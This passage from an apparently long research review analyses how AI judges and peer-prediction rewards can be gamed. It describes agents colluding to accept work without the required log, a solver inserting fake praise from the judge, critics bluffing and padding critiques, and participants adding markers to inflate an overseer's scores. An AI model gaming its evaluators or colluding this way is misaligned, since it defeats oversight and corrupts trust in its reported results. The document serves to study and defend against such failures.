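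Accuracy can therefore rise at first if the majority is usually right. But the reward is just as high for a confident mistake, and a model that gives the same answer to every question gets the maximum reward. *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?* reports improvement followed by collapse, which fits this account. Subtracting agreement across questions, as the 2013 rule does, would remove the reward for giving one answer to everything, but a model that consistently gives the same wrong answer to a given question would still be rewarded if its wrong answers differ between questions.

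Agents can also learn to approve each other's work within a single long conversation, with no change to their weights. Luo, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *PROVE*, studied this in November 2026, using a game that Shi, Zhang and Yang had designed. Two agents work through ten episodes, each of which goes as follows:

1. Each agent completes its own task, such as analysing code, and the environment keeps a log of its tool calls.
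2. The agents exchange short messages.
3. Each agent accepts or rejects the other's work. The rules allow acceptance only if the other agent's complete log has arrived.
4. Both agents earn 10 points for each verdict that correctly says whether the work was right.
5. Each agent writes a private note that it can read in later episodes.

In the main version, the complete log is too long to send. It usually has 3,000 to 17,000 characters, and an agent can send only about 1,000 per episode, so the agents should reject every time.

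The points reward breaking the rule against accepting work without the log. If the other agent's work is right with probability p, accepting it without the log earns 10p points on average, and rejecting it earns 10(1 − p). The untrained model, Qwen3.6-27B, solved 87% of its tasks, so its verdict earned an average of 8.7 points if it broke the rule and 1.3 if it obeyed.

An extra penalty for accepting wrong work is not a robust fix. Suppose a correct verdict earns 1, a wrong one costs 1, and accepting wrong work costs a further λ. Accepting without the log still pays more unless

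λ ≥ (4p − 2) / (1 − p)

The penalty λ must be about 11 at p = 0.87 and 36 at p = 0.95, so it has to grow as the agents become more capable.

Luo and colleagues call it collusion when both agents accept without the log. The word is slightly misleading, because accepting earns an agent more points whatever the other does, so neither needs the other's cooperation. The agents are learning that the scoring conflicts with the rule. No untrained agent accepted without the log in the first episode, but all of them had done so by the sixth. After the game marked a rejection as wrong, the agent relaxed the rule in its private note in 78% of cases, and 72% of those notes led to an acceptance in the next episode.

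The remedy, PROVE, trains the model on a different reward while leaving the points in the game unchanged:

| | Accept | Reject |
|---|---|---|
| Complete log arrived, verdict correct | +1 | +1 |
| Complete log arrived, verdict wrong | −1 | −1 |
| Complete log did not arrive | −1 | 0 |

A program matches the log's text to check whether it arrived, so no language model judges this. The training also rewards each agent for solving its own task. When Luo and colleagues removed that reward, the share of tasks solved after four updates was 80.8%, compared with 86.7% with it.

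After 192 training games of six episodes each, the share of episodes in which both agents accepted without the log fell from 65% to 1%. Task success barely changed, at 86.5% compared with 87%. The trained model also resisted an untrained partner, accepting without the log in 8.5% of its verdicts. In a version of the game where the log could get through, it accepted 92% of the time once the log had arrived, the same as before training, so it had not learned to reject everything.

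On the same tasks, the ten models in the original study colluded in between 14% and 85% of episodes, with Claude Opus 4.6 at 82%. Those models had no training on this game, so the comparison shows that greater capability alone doesn't prevent collusion. It doesn't show that PROVE makes a model more trustworthy in general. The test covered only ten sequences of tasks in one environment. The training reward also uses the correct answers to the tasks, so PROVE can teach agents to follow a rule about evidence but can't substitute for correct answers when nobody knows them.

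### When everyone makes the same mistake

Models can match each other without being rewarded for it, as Kohli's nine judges did when they made overlapping errors. Such errors can raise peer prediction payments while accuracy falls.

Suppose that on a fifth of the items in the running example, a misleading article makes both participants see the opposite of the truth. Their accuracy falls from 75% to 60%. Their reports now match 70.4% of the time on the same item and 50.3% of the time on different items, so the 2013 rule pays them 0.201 each instead of 0.125. If one participant notices the error and corrects it on every affected item, that participant's payment drops to 0.001.

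*Incentivizing Evaluation via Limited Access to Ground Truth* (Gao, Wright and Leyton-Brown, 2016) shows that this weakness is general. It considers participants who can observe an item's quality with effort, or some other shared signal without effort, such as the length of an essay. The proof takes any two kinds of signal that a payment rule could elicit. Reporting one of them must pay at least as much as reporting the other. If that one is the effortless signal and the other is quality, participants strictly prefer to report the effortless signal, because it pays at least as much and saves them the effort of observing quality.

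The result covers every rule that bases payment only on participants' reports and requires no knowledge of how the signals arise. Under such a rule, the organiser cannot rule out that the low-effort signal pays better, although it may not always do so.

### Checking a few answers

The alternative is to check some reports against a trusted evaluation, such as a teaching assistant's grade. Gao and colleagues pay a participant when their report matches the trusted evaluation of the same item, and deduct money when their report on one item matches the trusted evaluation of another. Unchecked reports earn a flat fee. Honesty can then be a dominant strategy, because the payment doesn't depend on what other participants do.

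Suppose the trusted evaluator is as accurate as the participants in the running example, a careful examination costs $1, and a point is worth $80. When the organiser checks a report, the participant earns $10 on average if they were honest and nothing if they reported only whether the item's serial number is even. If the organiser checks one report in ten, an honest participant earns an average of $1 per report, which is enough to cover the examination.

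Suppose the organiser tries to save money by using peer prediction for the other nine. If the 2013 rule is applied to these unchecked reports at the same $80 per point, participants who all report on the serial number earn $40 on each, while honest participants earn $10, less $1 for effort. The organiser would have to check more than 77% of reports before honesty paid everyone better. Smaller peer payments would reduce that figure, but never below the 10% that suffices with a flat fee. Gao and colleagues prove that peer prediction needs at least as much checking as a flat fee under all the rules of this general kind that they knew of.

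Their comparison concerns the equilibrium that is most profitable for the participants. Peer prediction might work without any checks if participants never find the low-effort signal. The result also covers only the number of checks, not the cost of the payments. Spot checks have some practical support, since the same researchers used a grading system of this kind in a large university class over three years and reported that it worked well.

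In model training, a flat reward for unchecked answers gives the policy no training signal, so this remedy means training only on the answers that someone checks. That helps when checking is expensive, but not when it is impossible. The subtraction could still be useful in a game like the one Luo and colleagues studied. An agent that accepts everything matches the truth equally often on the same task and on a different one, so it would earn nothing on average.

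### Paying only for what a model does not already know

Sometimes the organiser can guess what the cheap signal is. Crowd workers who label data for a living can copy a chatbot's answers, and an organiser can ask the same chatbot. Zhang, Pang and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating LLM-corrupted Crowdsourcing Data Without Ground Truth*, use this to adapt a general version of the 2013 rule:

1. The organiser has a language model answer the questions and groups them by its answer.
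2. A worker gains a point for agreeing with a peer on a question.
3. The worker loses a point for agreeing with the peer's answer to another question from the same group.

If two workers copy exactly the answers that the organiser collected from the model, all their reports within a group are identical. They then agree as often on different questions as on the same question, so they earn nothing. The rule pays for the mutual information between the workers' reports, conditional on the model's answer. Kong and Schoenebeck proposed conditional mutual information as a way to remove superficial agreement.

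In the running example, suppose the model is as accurate as an honest worker. Without the grouping, two workers who paste the same model answer earn 0.495, compared with 0.125 for honest workers. With the grouping, the copiers earn 0 and honest workers earn 0.093. But a chatbot may answer differently each time, so the organiser's copy won't always match the workers' copies. If any two of its answers agree about 90% of the time, copying earns 0.077, which is still less than the 0.099 for honest work. If they agree only 82% of the time, copying again earns more than honest work, at 0.115 compared with 0.105.

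Zhang and colleagues measured this on real data, using labels from humans and five language models for offensive comments and for preferences between chatbot answers. Separate answers from one model remained correlated even after they grouped the questions by a third answer from that model. Grouping by a different model's answers often removed much less of the correlation. Still, when the organiser grouped by answers from the same model the copyists used, two humans' labels consistently shared more information with each other than a model's labels shared with a human's. Before this grouping, GPT-4's labels on the preference data had shared more information with a human's than two human experts' labels shared with each other.

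They then replaced some workers with simulated cheats, who copied GPT-4, answered at random or nearly always gave the most common label. The table shows the AUC, here the chance that a real worker scores higher than a cheat. The figures in brackets mark the bottom tenth of the trials, which used different mixtures of cheats:

| Data | Output agreement | Rule without the model's answers | Rule with the model's answers |
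|---|---|---|---|
| Hateful comments | 0.66 (0.45) | 0.84 (0.75) | 0.85 (0.81) |
| Offensive comments | 0.80 (0.68) | 0.92 (0.88) | 0.94 (0.91) |
| Toxic comments | 0.60 (0.40) | 0.89 (0.83) | 0.91 (0.87) |
| Preferences between answers | 0.65 (0.40) | 0.70 (0.43) | 0.85 (0.77) |

The improvement is small on the comments and large on the preferences, where the ordinary rule could do worse than chance. The organiser doesn't need the model's answer to every question, since answers to half of them were enough to beat the ordinary rule in almost every case.

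The method is best at catching plain copying. Zhang and colleagues prove that workers who form their own opinion and then combine it with the model's can earn more than honest workers whenever the organiser's sample fails to capture everything the copied answers have in common. They consider this behaviour unlikely among people who cheat to save effort. A policy in training has no effort to save, so it could learn to combine its own answer with the model's if that raised its reward.

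The method also assumes that human judgement is the standard and that the model's answers are the low-effort signal. When all the participants are language models, grouping by another model's answers removes some of the credit for shared mistakes, but it also removes credit for correct knowledge the models share.

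## Can the judge itself be given a reason to be honest?

Honest and independent participants can still receive the wrong payments if the model that scores them is biased. Most guarantees for peer prediction assume an honest scorer, as Qiu and colleagues did in their experiments. A language model can break that assumption through habits that distort its output, such as favouring familiar wording. It may also have a stake in the outcome, if it gains when a particular participant does well or a particular decision goes through. A larger payment can outweigh a stake, but it won't change a habit unless someone uses it to train the model.

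### Judges that favour their own answers

The best-documented habit is self-preference, a judge's tendency to rate its own answers more highly than other judges do. It is hard to measure, because a strong model should often prefer its own answers. Ansari, Natarajan and colleagues (2026), in *The Judge Is Not Impartial*, dealt with this by keeping the answer fixed and changing the judge. Eight models, two each from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Alibaba's Qwen family, answered 620 clinical questions that US doctors had asked. Each model then ranked all eight answers to every question, without seeing who had written them. The self-preference for an answer is

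average rank from the seven other judges − rank from its own judge

All eight models favoured their own answers. On average, a judge ranked its own answer 1.22 places higher than the other judges did, out of a possible seven. The figure ranged from 0.32 for Qwen3.8-27B to 2.94 for GPT-5.6 Sol. The panel as a whole ranked Claude Opus 5's answers first, so its self-preference was only 0.97 even though it put its own answers above 99.4% of the competing ones. Qwen3.8-27B preferred its own answer in 18.8% of comparisons, but ranked it higher than the other judges did.

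The judges showed this self-preference even though the names were hidden. When the researchers revealed the names, it fell slightly, by 0.09 places. It was still 1.26 places when they removed the list of scoring criteria. The judges were probably responding out of habit to a style or choice of content that they shared with the answer, rather than because they had a stake in the result. The measure cannot show which judge was right, and doctors had not finished reviewing the answers.

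Judges also favour their relatives. Awuni, Achenie and colleagues (2026), in *Who Judges Matters*, had judges from four open model families compare pairs of answers, none of which the judge had written itself. An answer received 6.7 percentage points more support from its own family's judge than from the others, ranging from 3.4 points for Llama to 8.4 for Gemma. On a subset of questions, adjusting for human preferences did not shrink the effect. Familiarity seems to explain much of it. Judges gave each token of their own family's text about twice the probability that they gave to other text, and adjusting for this reduced the effect by 61%, although that doesn't prove that familiarity caused it. (The judges had a larger fault as well. In 55% of cases, they named a different winner when the researchers swapped the order of the answers.)

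The preference varies a good deal in size. In *MLLM-as-a-Judge Exhibits Model Preference Bias* (2026), every multimodal judge showed some self-preference, but GPT-4o showed relatively little. *Generating Constructive Feedback on Stories via Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports small family biases, and one Qwen judge was slightly harsher on its own family than the other judges were.

In training, it may be harmless for a judge to give the same bonus to every answer from its own model family. If one policy writes all the answers in a group, GRPO removes the bonus when it subtracts the group's average reward. But some of those answers will resemble the judge's writing more than others, and if the judge gives them a larger bonus, training will push the policy towards the judge's style.

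### Paying for accurate forecasts

A scoring model that estimates probabilities makes forecasts, and the organiser can check them because the peer's report eventually arrives. Qiu and colleagues use this to define a payment for the scoring model as well as for the participants. For each pair of participants, the scoring model earns

log P(target given source) + log P(target)

with source and target as before. Each term is the logarithmic scoring rule applied to the target's actual answer.

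To see why honesty maximises each term, let p be the probability the model really gives to an answer and q the probability it reports. The expected change in payment from reporting q instead of p is

sum over answers of p × log(q/p)

The logarithm is concave, so an average of logarithms is at most the logarithm of the average. The average of q/p, weighted by p, is the sum of the reported probabilities, which is 1. Since log 1 is zero, the expected change is never positive, and it is zero only if every q equals p.

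In the running example, a scoring model that has read a report of "high" should give a 66.4% chance that the peer will also report "high". A small exaggeration lowers its expected payment very little. Reporting 70% lowers it by 0.003, and reporting 80% lowers it by 0.051.

The organiser also has to keep the source's answer out of the prompt for the second term. The logarithmic rule rewards the model for making the best forecast it can from everything it has seen. If the model had seen the source's answer, it would do best to report the same probability in both terms, and the source would earn nothing. Qiu and colleagues avoid this by using two separate prompts.

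This payment can withstand some kinds of stake. Suppose the scoring model gains k points for every point that a favoured source earns. Since the source earns the difference between the two terms, the scoring model's total is

(1 + k) × log P(target given source) + (1 − k) × log P(target)

If k is between −1 and 1, both weights are positive and honest probabilities still maximise the total. If k is above 1, the second weight is negative, and the model gains by giving the target's likely answers very low probabilities at first, so that the source appears to have improved the forecast enormously. This incentive to be honest also depends on the stake being proportional to the source's score. If the scoring model instead gains only when its favourite comes top of a ranking, a small exaggeration might be enough to change the winner.

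Qiu and colleagues did not use this reward for the judge in their experiments. They explain that weak models worked well as scorers and that other evidence suggests weak models tend not to deceive. They present the reward as a safeguard in case even weak models become untrustworthy in the future.

Awarding points to a scoring model doesn't change its weights, so the organiser has to use the points to train it. Developers already train language models to give high log-probabilities to real text, so this would be more of the same training, on the participants' answers. It should correct a scoring model that predicts everyone will write as it does, because the model would lose points whenever they didn't. But if all the participants belong to the scoring model's own family, that prediction is accurate and the training wouldn't change it.

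More accurate forecasts might also make the scores worse. In one of Qiu and colleagues' tests, the correlation between a peer prediction score and the correctness of an individual answer fell from 0.19 with a half-billion-parameter scoring model to −0.16 with a 7-billion-parameter one. For direct verdicts, the correlation rose from −0.02 to 0.24. Larger models usually predict text better, so training a scoring model to forecast more accurately could remove whatever makes small ones useful.

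The form of the score also affects familiarity bias. A raw score of log P(target given source) is higher whenever the target's style is easy for the scoring model to predict. Subtracting log P(target) removes most of that advantage. The participant's own text appears only in the prompt, so the model never scores how familiar it is. Shared vocabulary between source and target remains a problem.

### A question with a known answer

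An organiser can also ask the scoring model a question whose answer the organiser already knows. One example is the question behind Robertson and Koyejo's TVD-MI, which is whether two reports come from the same source. The organiser assembled the pairs and can therefore check the answer without understanding the reports. The model is prompted to look for shared details that would be unlikely in reports from different sources.

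The TVD-MI score can be written as TPR + TNR − 1. Here TPR is the share of same-item pairs that the model labels "same", and TNR, the true-negative rate, is the share of different-item pairs that it labels "different". The proof that this score never exceeds the total-variation information is short:

1. Let P be the frequency of each pair of reports on the same item, and Q its frequency on different items. Suppose the model says "same" for some set of pairs.
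2. TPR is the sum of P over that set, and 1 − TNR is the sum of Q over it. The score is therefore the sum of P − Q over the set.
3. This sum is largest when the set contains every pair for which P is greater than Q and no pair for which it is smaller.
4. Over all possible pairs, P − Q adds up to zero, so the positive differences equal half of all the absolute differences. That is the total-variation information.

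Here are four rules that a scoring model could follow in the running example:

| When the model says "same" | TPR | TNR | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| The two reports match | 0.63 | 0.495 | 0.125 |
| Both reports are "high" | 0.365 | 0.6975 | 0.0625 |
| Always | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| The two reports differ | 0.37 | 0.505 | −0.125 |

If the organiser shows equal numbers of both kinds of pair, the first rule is also the honest one, because "same" is then the more likely answer exactly when P exceeds Q. Paying the model its score therefore rewards its best judgement. (The limit applies to the true rates. A score from a small sample can exceed it by luck.)

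Of the remedies here, this question protects most directly against self-preference. Suppose a scoring model answers "same" more often when it sees its own family's style. It will do so for both same-item and different-item pairs, so if both rates rise equally, the extra hits and false alarms cancel. But if the model reads its own family's reports more accurately, it will match them better, and they will still score higher. Robertson and Koyejo's main tests can't show how much this matters, because GPT-4o-mini both wrote almost all the reports and scored them.

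Robertson and Koyejo treat the scoring model, which they call the overseer, as a player in the game. Each participant's reward is the estimated amount of information it has in common with its peers, and the overseer's reward is the sum of the participants' rewards. They argue that this aligns everyone's incentives and makes truthful estimation the overseer's best response.

That is correct if the reports are already fixed. The organiser counts the overseer's hits and false alarms, so the overseer can't raise its pay by inflating an estimate and can only try to classify the pairs well. But the same payment rewards everyone for making the pairs easier to classify. In the running example, two honest participants earn 0.125 each and the overseer earns 0.25. If both participants write a unique serial number on every report about an item, the overseer can classify almost every pair correctly. Each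 participant then earns nearly 1 and the overseer nearly 2, even if the reports contain nothing about the item's quality.

This arrangement is stable, even though it aligns the players' incentives with each other's and not with the organiser's. If the overseer looks only for serial numbers, a participant who leaves them out earns nothing, and if the participants always include them, the overseer has no reason to look for anything else. Nobody has to propose the arrangement, because inserted markers already raised the scores that an untrained scoring model gave. Training both sides on the shared payment would probably make participants add more markers and the overseer rely on them more.

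Robertson and Koyejo acknowledge that they did not test participants who add as much detail from the source as possible, useful or not, to increase the overlap. An organiser could reduce the problem by rewarding the overseer for its accuracy on old reports, written before anyone had a reason to add markers. The overseer would then gain nothing from the participants' coordination, although the participants would still gain from it.

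### What a stake can buy

Suppose the scoring model does have an interest in what the organiser decides. No finite budget can remove the effect of such interests entirely, but Wüthrich and colleagues also calculated how small it can be. Their experts forecast an event that later either happens or doesn't, and a decision depends on the forecasts. Leaving out constants and logarithmic factors, for a decision that follows the average forecast in a straight line, the smallest distortion that any payment rule can guarantee is

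(total stake / budget) × (slope² / number of experts)

The slope is the amount by which the decision changes as the average forecast goes from 0 to 1.

Their example is a city that will spend $30 million on flood barriers plus $100 million times the average forecast of a severe flood. It has 20 experts and $5 million to pay them. Their mechanism pays each expert

budget / (3 × number of experts) × (o × r − r²/2 + 1)

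where r is the expert's forecast and o is 1 if the flood happens and 0 if it doesn't. An expert who forecasts 90% earns about $125,000 if there is a flood and $50,000 if there isn't.

Now suppose each expert also gains a tenth of a cent for every dollar the city spends. Overstating the risk by six percentage points raises spending by $300,000, which earns the expert $300 but lowers their expected payment by only $150, because the penalty grows with the square of the error while the gain grows in proportion to it. Six points is the most profitable exaggeration with these figures. If all 20 experts do the same, the city overspends by $6 million.

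In general, an expert's best exaggeration under this payment is 3 × stake × slope / budget. Doubling the budget therefore halves the distortion. Doubling the slope quadruples it, because each expert exaggerates twice as much and the decision responds twice as strongly to the exaggeration.

Adding experts helps only if the total stake stays the same. Doubling the number of experts to 40, who each gain a tenth of a cent per dollar, also doubles the total stake, and the city still overspends by $6 million. A panel of judges from one model family has the same problem if its members all share the same interest. Wüthrich and colleagues add that spreading a fixed budget over more experts leaves each with less reason to work carefully.

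Thresholds are particularly vulnerable. If the decision jumps at a cut-off, the guaranteed distortion is in some cases at least a sixteenth of that jump, however large the budget or small the stake. A developer who trains only on the highest-scoring answer, or a search engine that drops every page below a fixed score, creates a similar jump. An interested judge would probably gain less from a small exaggeration if the reward rose gradually with the score. For decisions that are steep in some places and flat in others, Wüthrich and colleagues' mechanism concentrates its incentives on the steep parts. In their simulation of a lender, calibrated to loan data from Uganda, the mechanism could raise profits.

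The prospects are better when the stake comes from a bribe. A construction company might promise each expert a share of whatever the city spends, but it would have to pay that share on the whole amount, including the $30 million the city would have spent anyway. In the flood example, a company that makes less than 10 cents of profit per dollar of spending would lose money on any such bribe, so it would not offer one. A large enough budget can therefore rule out bribery completely, but it can only reduce the effect of an expert's own interests.

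All of these payments need an outcome that can later be observed. A verdict on an essay has none, but a forecast of a peer's report does, and so does the same-source question. An organiser could therefore use the formula as a rough guide to how heavily a scoring model's accuracy must count in its training when the model also stands to gain from the decision. The formula helps less with self-preference. Ansari and colleagues' judges favoured their own answers without seeing the names, so there may be no outside gain for a larger payment to outweigh.

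## Does rewarding an opponent for finding errors protect the judge?

If no one will ever learn whether a verdict was right, an organiser cannot reward the judge for accuracy. In debate, the organiser instead rewards a second participant for pointing out errors that the judge might miss. The judge still gives the verdict, but only after reading the case against the answer.

### Who gets paid

Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018), in *AI safety via debate*, proposed training two models to argue in front of a human judge, who decides which of them said the most true and useful things. One model's gain is the other's loss. In August 2026, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026), in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, reported training a model at Google DeepMind on a simpler version with a language model as the judge:

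1. A solver writes a solution to a mathematics problem.
2. A critic reads the solution and writes a short critique.
3. The judge reads both and decides whether the solver's final answer is right. It does this eight times.
4. The solver receives r, the share of the eight votes in its favour, and the critic receives 1 − r.

If six votes favour the solver, it earns 0.75 and the critic earns 0.25.

The hope is that a judge can check a criticism even when it could not have found the error itself. Irving and colleagues give the example of a debater who states how many primes there are below a million. The judge cannot do the whole count, but it can add and can test whether a single number is prime. The debater must also give counts for each half of the range that add up to the total. If the total is false, at least one of these counts is false too, and the opponent identifies a false one. The debater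 then splits that half in the same way, and after about 20 rounds the judge has only one number left to test.

Criticism of ordinary text is less clear-cut, and the critic also profits when the judge rejects a right answer. Suppose a judge working alone accepts 95% of right answers and 80% of wrong ones, so that TPR − FPR is 0.15. If careful work costs $1 and raises the chance of being right by 0.4, it takes a payment of about $16.70 to make that work worthwhile. A critic who exposes real errors might cut the acceptance of wrong answers to 30%, which lowers the payment to $3.85. But if the critic's false objections also cut the acceptance of right answers to 60%, the payment is $8.30. In general,

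new TPR − FPR = old TPR − FPR + t − f

where t is the amount by which criticism lowers the acceptance of wrong answers, and f is the amount by which it lowers the acceptance of right ones. Debate strengthens the solver's incentive only if t is larger than f. Irving and colleagues make a similar assumption when they say that lying must be harder than refuting a lie.

### Can judges follow a true criticism?

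Experiments without training suggest that a critic can help some judges. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) paired stronger models with weaker judges on programming and logic puzzles. In three of five pairings, verdicts were significantly better with a critic than when the solver only argued for its own answer. The judges endorsed wrong answers 7 to 10 percentage points less often and rejected right ones about as often as before. In the other two pairings, the critic was no better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones, and the judge tended to summarise the criticism instead of checking it. The critics were free to agree with the solver and got no reward for winning, so the experiment is only weak evidence of how well judges resist a critic trained to win.

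Other results are less consistent. In *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024) found that when the judge could see everything the debaters saw, debate had mixed effects compared with letting the judge answer alone. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026), debates between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 raised human judges' accuracy from 41% to 58%. The same kind of debate raised GPT-5.2's accuracy as a judge from 85% to 90% but lowered Claude Sonnet 4's from 85% to 79%, although the fall was not statistically significant.

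*Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024) reports that judges became more accurate as debaters trained against each other on questions about short stories. That study assigned each debater an answer to defend, whereas the DeepMind solver chooses its own, so training can also make its answers better or worse.

### The DeepMind experiment

The policy, a model of the Gemini 2.5 Flash class, played both the solver and the critic. The judge was the smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, which the researchers never updated. They used competition-style problems with known answers, but hid those answers from the judge and left them out of the debate reward. The judge could solve about 66% of the problems itself. The policy began slightly below that and soon passed it.

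Kenton and colleagues compared debate with two other rewards, the verdict of the same judge without a critic and a check against the true answers. They measured accuracy on problems outside the training set:

| Reward | Training runs | Peak accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Judge alone | 3 | 72.6% |
| Debate | 4 | 74.7% |
| True answers | 1 | 77.3% |

Training on true answers, which shows roughly how much improvement was available, beat the judge alone by 4.67 percentage points. Debate beat the judge alone by 2.11 points, or 45% of that improvement. The 45% is rather uncertain because the result for training on true answers comes from a single run. Kenton and colleagues estimate a 99.87% probability that debate's peak was really higher than the judge's, but acknowledge that this is overconfident because it treats several answers to the same problem as independent.

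With the judge alone, accuracy fell after its peak while reward kept rising, as in other experiments that trained a policy on a lone judge's verdict. With debate, accuracy levelled off near its peak. A developer who has no answers to check against cannot tell when accuracy has peaked, so a method that keeps accuracy near its peak is more useful than the two-point difference suggests.

The researchers tracked the judge with the Matthews correlation coefficient, which is 1 when every verdict is right and 0 when verdicts have no relation to the truth. It can be written as

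(TPR − FPR) × √(p(1 − p) / (q(1 − q)))

where p is the share of answers that are right and q is the share that the judge accepts. The correlation fell steadily with the judge alone and stayed stable for much longer with debate.

Without a critic, the solver learned to write approving comments in the voice of the judge or of an imaginary critic. About 90% of its solutions contained such comments 30% of the way through training, and nearly all did by 60%. In one problem, a secretary always types the letter on top of a pile. Nine letters arrive during the day, the eighth has been typed by lunch, and the solver must count the possible typing orders for after lunch. The solver assumed that the ninth letter would be typed first after lunch, answered 128, and added several lines in which the judge and critic praised its logic. The correct answer is 704, because the ninth letter might already be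 typed or might arrive later in the afternoon. The judge repeated the solver's reasoning and accepted its answer.

With a critic, the judge had something specific to check. In another problem, the solver calculated the minimum of an expression using a boundary value that the variables could not reach. The critic pointed this out in a few sentences. The judge tried and failed to find the correct minimum, but it could confirm the objection and ruled against the solver. This is the best case for debate, because the judge recognised an error in a problem it couldn't solve.

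Debate also trained more slowly, because the researchers cut the learning rate to a quarter to keep the two-player training stable and only about half of each batch trained the solver. Slower training might itself delay exploitation of the judge, so some of the stability may not be due to the critic. Slower training is probably not the whole explanation, since early debate runs without a limit on the critic's length collapsed.

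### A weaker judge and a reply

Kenton and colleagues then weakened the judge by switching off its extended reasoning and limiting its responses to under 50 words. They also tried adding a third turn, in which the solver replied to the critique. The judge's correlation with the truth held up best with the reply, less well with only a critique and worst with no critic, and accuracy followed the same order. With the reply, the weakened judge produced accuracy nearly as high as the ordinary judge had with only a critique.

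Letting the solver reply did not help with the ordinary judge, and Elasky and colleagues also found that rebuttals made no measurable difference in debates without training. The reply probably helped with the weakened judge because its critic had learned to bluff. The critic invented quotations from the solution and falsely accused the solver of misreading the problem, and the solver could deny these claims in a reply. But the solver also used capital letters and accusations in its replies, so the extra turn improved the verdicts without making either side more honest.

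### When the critic manipulates the judge

In early runs without a word limit, the critic wrote longer and longer critiques until it won on almost every problem. The judge tended to favor the longer argument. Brown-Cohen and Kenton report in a post about the study, also titled *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, that the solver's accuracy then collapsed.

The solver's opponent, the critic, can also manipulate the judge. Its report is the critique and its score is 1 − r, so padding that wins votes without identifying an error raises its score without adding information about the problem. This lowers the solver's reward even when its answer is honest and correct. Once the critic wins nearly every time, right and wrong solutions earn almost the same reward, so training does little to favour the right ones.

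The critic has a built-in advantage because it sees the solution before it writes. When one version of its instructions called it an honest broker and told it to confirm correct solutions, it often did so early in training but rarely by the end, because it was rewarded for objecting. Brown-Cohen and Kenton consider its lies acceptable as long as the solver's answers improve, since developers would deploy only the solver's first answer. They compare the critic to a lawyer who must argue a case whatever the truth.

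The remedy was to limit critiques to 50, 100 or 150 words and to penalize longer ones more the further they exceeded the limit. The critic could still reason privately at any length. All three limits prevented the collapse and produced similar peak accuracy, but at 150 words the critic became more aggressive and occasionally dominated. The limit works if it reduces f more than t, which requires empty persuasion to need more words than a real objection. This may be true of an algebra mistake, but explaining a subtle flaw in a long argument can easily take more than 150 words, and the judge may then accept the flawed argument. Kenton and colleagues see this as a serious drawback, and they expect critics to exploit the judge unless something restrains them.

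To see how well a critic could do, they also trained one with rewards calculated from the true answers, without showing it those answers. It learned to classify solutions correctly when rewarded for that, but improved only slowly when rewarded for bringing the judge to the correct verdict. A critic can therefore correctly classify a solution as wrong and still fail to persuade the judge, perhaps because the judge changes its verdict too rarely or its votes are too noisy for the critic to learn from.

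### Rising accuracy with a misled judge

A concurrent study by Wells and colleagues (2026) had a similar design, including a weaker judge and a comparison with true answers. Kenton and colleagues report that the study's solver became more accurate while its critic increasingly exploited the judge with spurious objections. The problems came from an easier collection, and the policy, a 30-billion-parameter Qwen3 model, could already solve most of them. Kenton and colleagues think this is why Wells and colleagues limited the policy's reasoning to 768 tokens. The DeepMind policy had more room to improve, and its judge's verdicts stayed about as closely related to the truth as before.

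The solver's accuracy can rise while the judge's verdicts get worse, because the solver's incentive to be right depends on the gap between how often the judge accepts right answers and how often it accepts wrong ones (TPR − FPR). Suppose, for illustration, that 70% of answers are right, and spurious objections cut the acceptance of right answers from 95% to 30% and of wrong ones from 80% to 10%. The share of correct verdicts falls from 72.5% to 48%, but TPR − FPR rises from 0.15 to 0.20, so the solver has slightly more reason to be right. A developer could tolerate such a critic if they need only the solver's answers, but not if they also want to use the verdicts to decide which answers to trust.

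### Debate beside peer prediction

Peer prediction and debate both use a second participant to make up for what the judge cannot do, but they need different things from it:

| | Debate | Peer prediction |
|---|---|---|
| The judge's task | Give a verdict on an answer after reading criticism of it | Estimate how well one report predicts or matches another |
| What the other participant must provide | True criticism that the judge can follow | Independent information about the question |
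| Combined payment | Fixed | Can usually rise if participants coordinate |
| Effect of a shared mistake | The critic may overlook it and leave the judge to catch it | Both participants may earn more |
| Typical manipulation | Persuasive but empty objections | Additions that make reports look alike |

Because the solver and critic divide a fixed total reward, they can't both earn more by colluding, which removes the usual motive for it. Under the 2005 peer prediction rule, by contrast, two reviewers can both earn more by always writing "high".

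Models that care about something besides the reward could still collude. Brown-Cohen and Kenton say somewhat misaligned models could easily cooperate to fool the judge, and that debate training relies on starting with models that don't. Kenton and colleagues tested a mild version of this by telling the solver to give wrong answers and the critic to argue for the wrong verdict. Even with the weakened judge, training restored the solver's accuracy to roughly the usual peak for debate, though the critic kept making up errors and the verdicts were worse. Instructions in a prompt are probably much easier to train away than a goal the model has learned.

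Nobody appears to have published a test of debate and peer prediction together. The DeepMind study had no peer prediction condition, and Qiu and colleagues compared peer prediction with direct ratings, not with debate. One way to combine them would be to have two critics examine a solution separately and reward them partly for identifying the same error. They are more likely to find the same real error than to invent the same false one. But the DeepMind critic learned to complain about ambiguous wording, and two critics could easily make the same complaint.

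## Do the guarantees hold when a model is optimised against the score?

The DeepMind critic learned to exploit its judge because training rewarded it for winning votes. A policy rewarded for shared information would be under similar pressure to exploit its judge. The data-processing inequality limits the true amount of shared information, but the reward is only an estimate of that amount, so training can raise the reward by increasing the error in the estimate.

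### How much an error can be worth

Xu and colleagues derive a limit on what a participant can gain this way. Suppose the average score is within ε of the true mutual information for every manipulation in some class, and for the honest report as well. Then:

1. The manipulated report's average score is at most its true information plus ε.
2. By the data-processing inequality, its true information is at most that of the honest report.
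3. The honest report's true information is at most its own average score plus ε.

Together, these steps mean that no manipulation in the class can gain more than 2ε on average. The worst case is a model that overestimates the manipulated report by ε and underestimates the honest one by ε.

In the running example, honest reports share 0.125 of total-variation information, and reports with a quarter of the answers flipped share 0.0625. If the score can be off by at most ε = 0.02, honest reports score at least 0.105 and flipped reports at most 0.0825, so flipping always lowers the score. If ε is 0.04, honest reports might score only 0.085 while flipped reports score 0.1025. The bound deters any distortion that destroys more than 2ε of information, but a change of style that destroys none could still raise the score by as much as 2ε.

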